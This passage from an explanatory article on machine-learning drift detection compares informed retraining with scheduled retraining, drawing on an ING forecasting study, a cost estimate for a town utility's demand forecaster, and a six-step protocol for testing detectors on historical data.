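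Better settings might have narrowed the gap. The limit, an error rate of 27%, may have been too low for this kind of model, since even the models retrained at fixed intervals were wrong about 30% of the time after the change. A rule that saved some retrainings for later would also have helped.

When the models also learned from every new observation, the choice of policy hardly mattered. On the artificial data and two real datasets, every policy came within 1.3 percentage points of never retraining. This result applies to a simple linear model, and Dasari didn't test delayed labels.

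*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested informed retraining on a real forecasting system at the bank ING. The data were 16 series of processor and memory use from eight machines, recorded over about nine months. Each series had its own model, which forecast the next two weeks. The researchers compared the bank's monthly retraining with retraining after an alarm from FEDD, a detector that summarises a series by features such as its variance and autocorrelation and looks for changes in them.

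FEDD reduced the number of retrainings by 50–67%. Forecast error was lower than with monthly retraining on seven series, the same on one and higher on eight. Averaged over all 16, it was 0.8% higher. The largest increase was 19.2%, for one machine's memory use. That machine had short, sudden changes. After each alarm, FEDD was inactive while it collected a new reference window, so it could miss a second change soon after the first.

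Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues conclude that informed retraining saves work with little loss of accuracy in most cases. But their comparison doesn't show that the savings required a detector. They didn't test retraining every two months, which would also have halved the number of retrainings. If that schedule had given the same accuracy, the bank could have saved the same work without a detector.

### What a detector can add

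The ING researchers want to avoid unnecessary retraining because the bank expects to forecast many more series, and a data scientist has to check each new model before it goes into use. Fewer retrainings would also leave more computing time to search for good model settings.

For the town, the value of an alarm depends on how much sooner the utility can respond. Suppose the utility retrains monthly, so it responds to a change after 15 days on average, and a detector would reduce that to 5. If a factory closure makes forecasts 3 MW too high and each megawatt-hour of error costs $10, responding ten days sooner saves 3 × 24 × 10 × $10 = $7,200. If investigating an alarm and retraining the model costs $1,000, the detector pays for itself when more than 1,000/7,200, or 14%, of its alarms are correct. This ignores the time needed to collect new training data. A detector with GMA's precision of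 5–8% would lose money.

Alarms can also help someone audit the forecaster. A log of alarms, with the distances and errors that triggered them, shows when the utility had reason to think something was wrong and what it did next. A log of monthly retrainings doesn't show this, because it looks the same whether or not the town has changed.

Retraining on a schedule can hide a fault. Suppose a meter starts recording demand 10% too low. After a few retrainings, the forecaster will learn to predict the faulty readings, and its measured errors will return to normal. The utility may then buy too little electricity for months. An alarm when the errors first rise could lead someone to check the meter.

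But an alarm doesn't identify the cause. The benchmark in *What Changed?* includes a stream with only covariate drift, where, according to the paper, retraining is the wrong response. Every error-based detector that the researchers could tune to raise no false alarms on drift-free data still raised an alarm on this stream. So the utility would need to compare errors in each temperature band before deciding what to do. Gower-Winter and colleagues also see value in detection, but they argue that research should shift its focus from when a change occurred to where and how.

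### A test protocol

The utility could test a detector on its own historical data as follows.

**1. The comparison should include simple baselines.** One should repeat the latest known demand for the same hour of the day. Others should include a forecaster that is never updated, one that learns continuously if the system allows it, and several that retrain on fixed schedules. At least one schedule should retrain as often as the detector does, so if the detector leads to four retrainings a year, the schedule should retrain every three months. For precision and recall, a similar baseline is a timer that raises alarms at the same average rate as the detector.

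**2. Holding back the outcomes.** The program should release each outcome, to the baselines as well, only when the utility would have received it. A day-ahead forecast can't use the previous hour's demand, so its simplest baseline is demand at the same hour on the latest day with a known value. The test should also count the time spent training and approving a new model, as Dasari's study did.

**3. The data should stay in order.** Shuffled data are easier to interpret, but *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* found that they can make a detector look much more reliable than it will be in use. The test should cover whole years so that it includes every season.

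**4. The utility can insert known changes.** It could add 4 MW to demand in every cold hour after a random date to imitate the heat pumps, or subtract 3 MW from every hour to imitate a factory closure. It should also insert gradual changes, changes that later reverse, and harmless changes such as extra hours at temperatures the forecaster already handles well. The real data may already contain drift, so the program should run the detector on each stream with and without the inserted change. If the detector raises an alarm within the acceptable period in 80% of runs with the change and 30% of runs without it, many of the apparent successes have nothing to do with the inserted change.

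With 50 independent trials, a recall of 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Trials that reuse the same few years are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The false alarm rate takes even longer to measure. If a detector raises three false alarms in three years, its estimated rate is one a year, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 a year.

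**5. Choose the settings on other data.** Cerqueira and colleagues tried 30 random settings for each detector and, for each dataset, chose the one with the best average F1 score on the other six. This improved the median score of most detectors and accounted for much of STEPD's success. The utility could choose settings on data from similar towns, or on earlier years and then test them once on later ones.

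An evaluation should also adjust the detectors to the same false-alarm rate before comparing their recall. When *What Changed?* set a target of no false alarms on separate drift-free streams, none of the settings tried for DDM or EDDM met it. Page–Hinkley met it only with a threshold so high that it missed every change in the SEA streams, and ADWIN missed 60% of them.

**6. Detection and forecasting results should be reported separately.** The detection results should include recall, precision, false alarms per year and delay for each kind and size of change. The forecasting results should include the error in each season, the error in the weeks after a change, and the number of retrainings. A yearly average could hide the effect of a detector that helps only for a few weeks. If retraining the same number of times on a schedule gives equally accurate forecasts, the detector is worth keeping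 only if someone will investigate its alarms.
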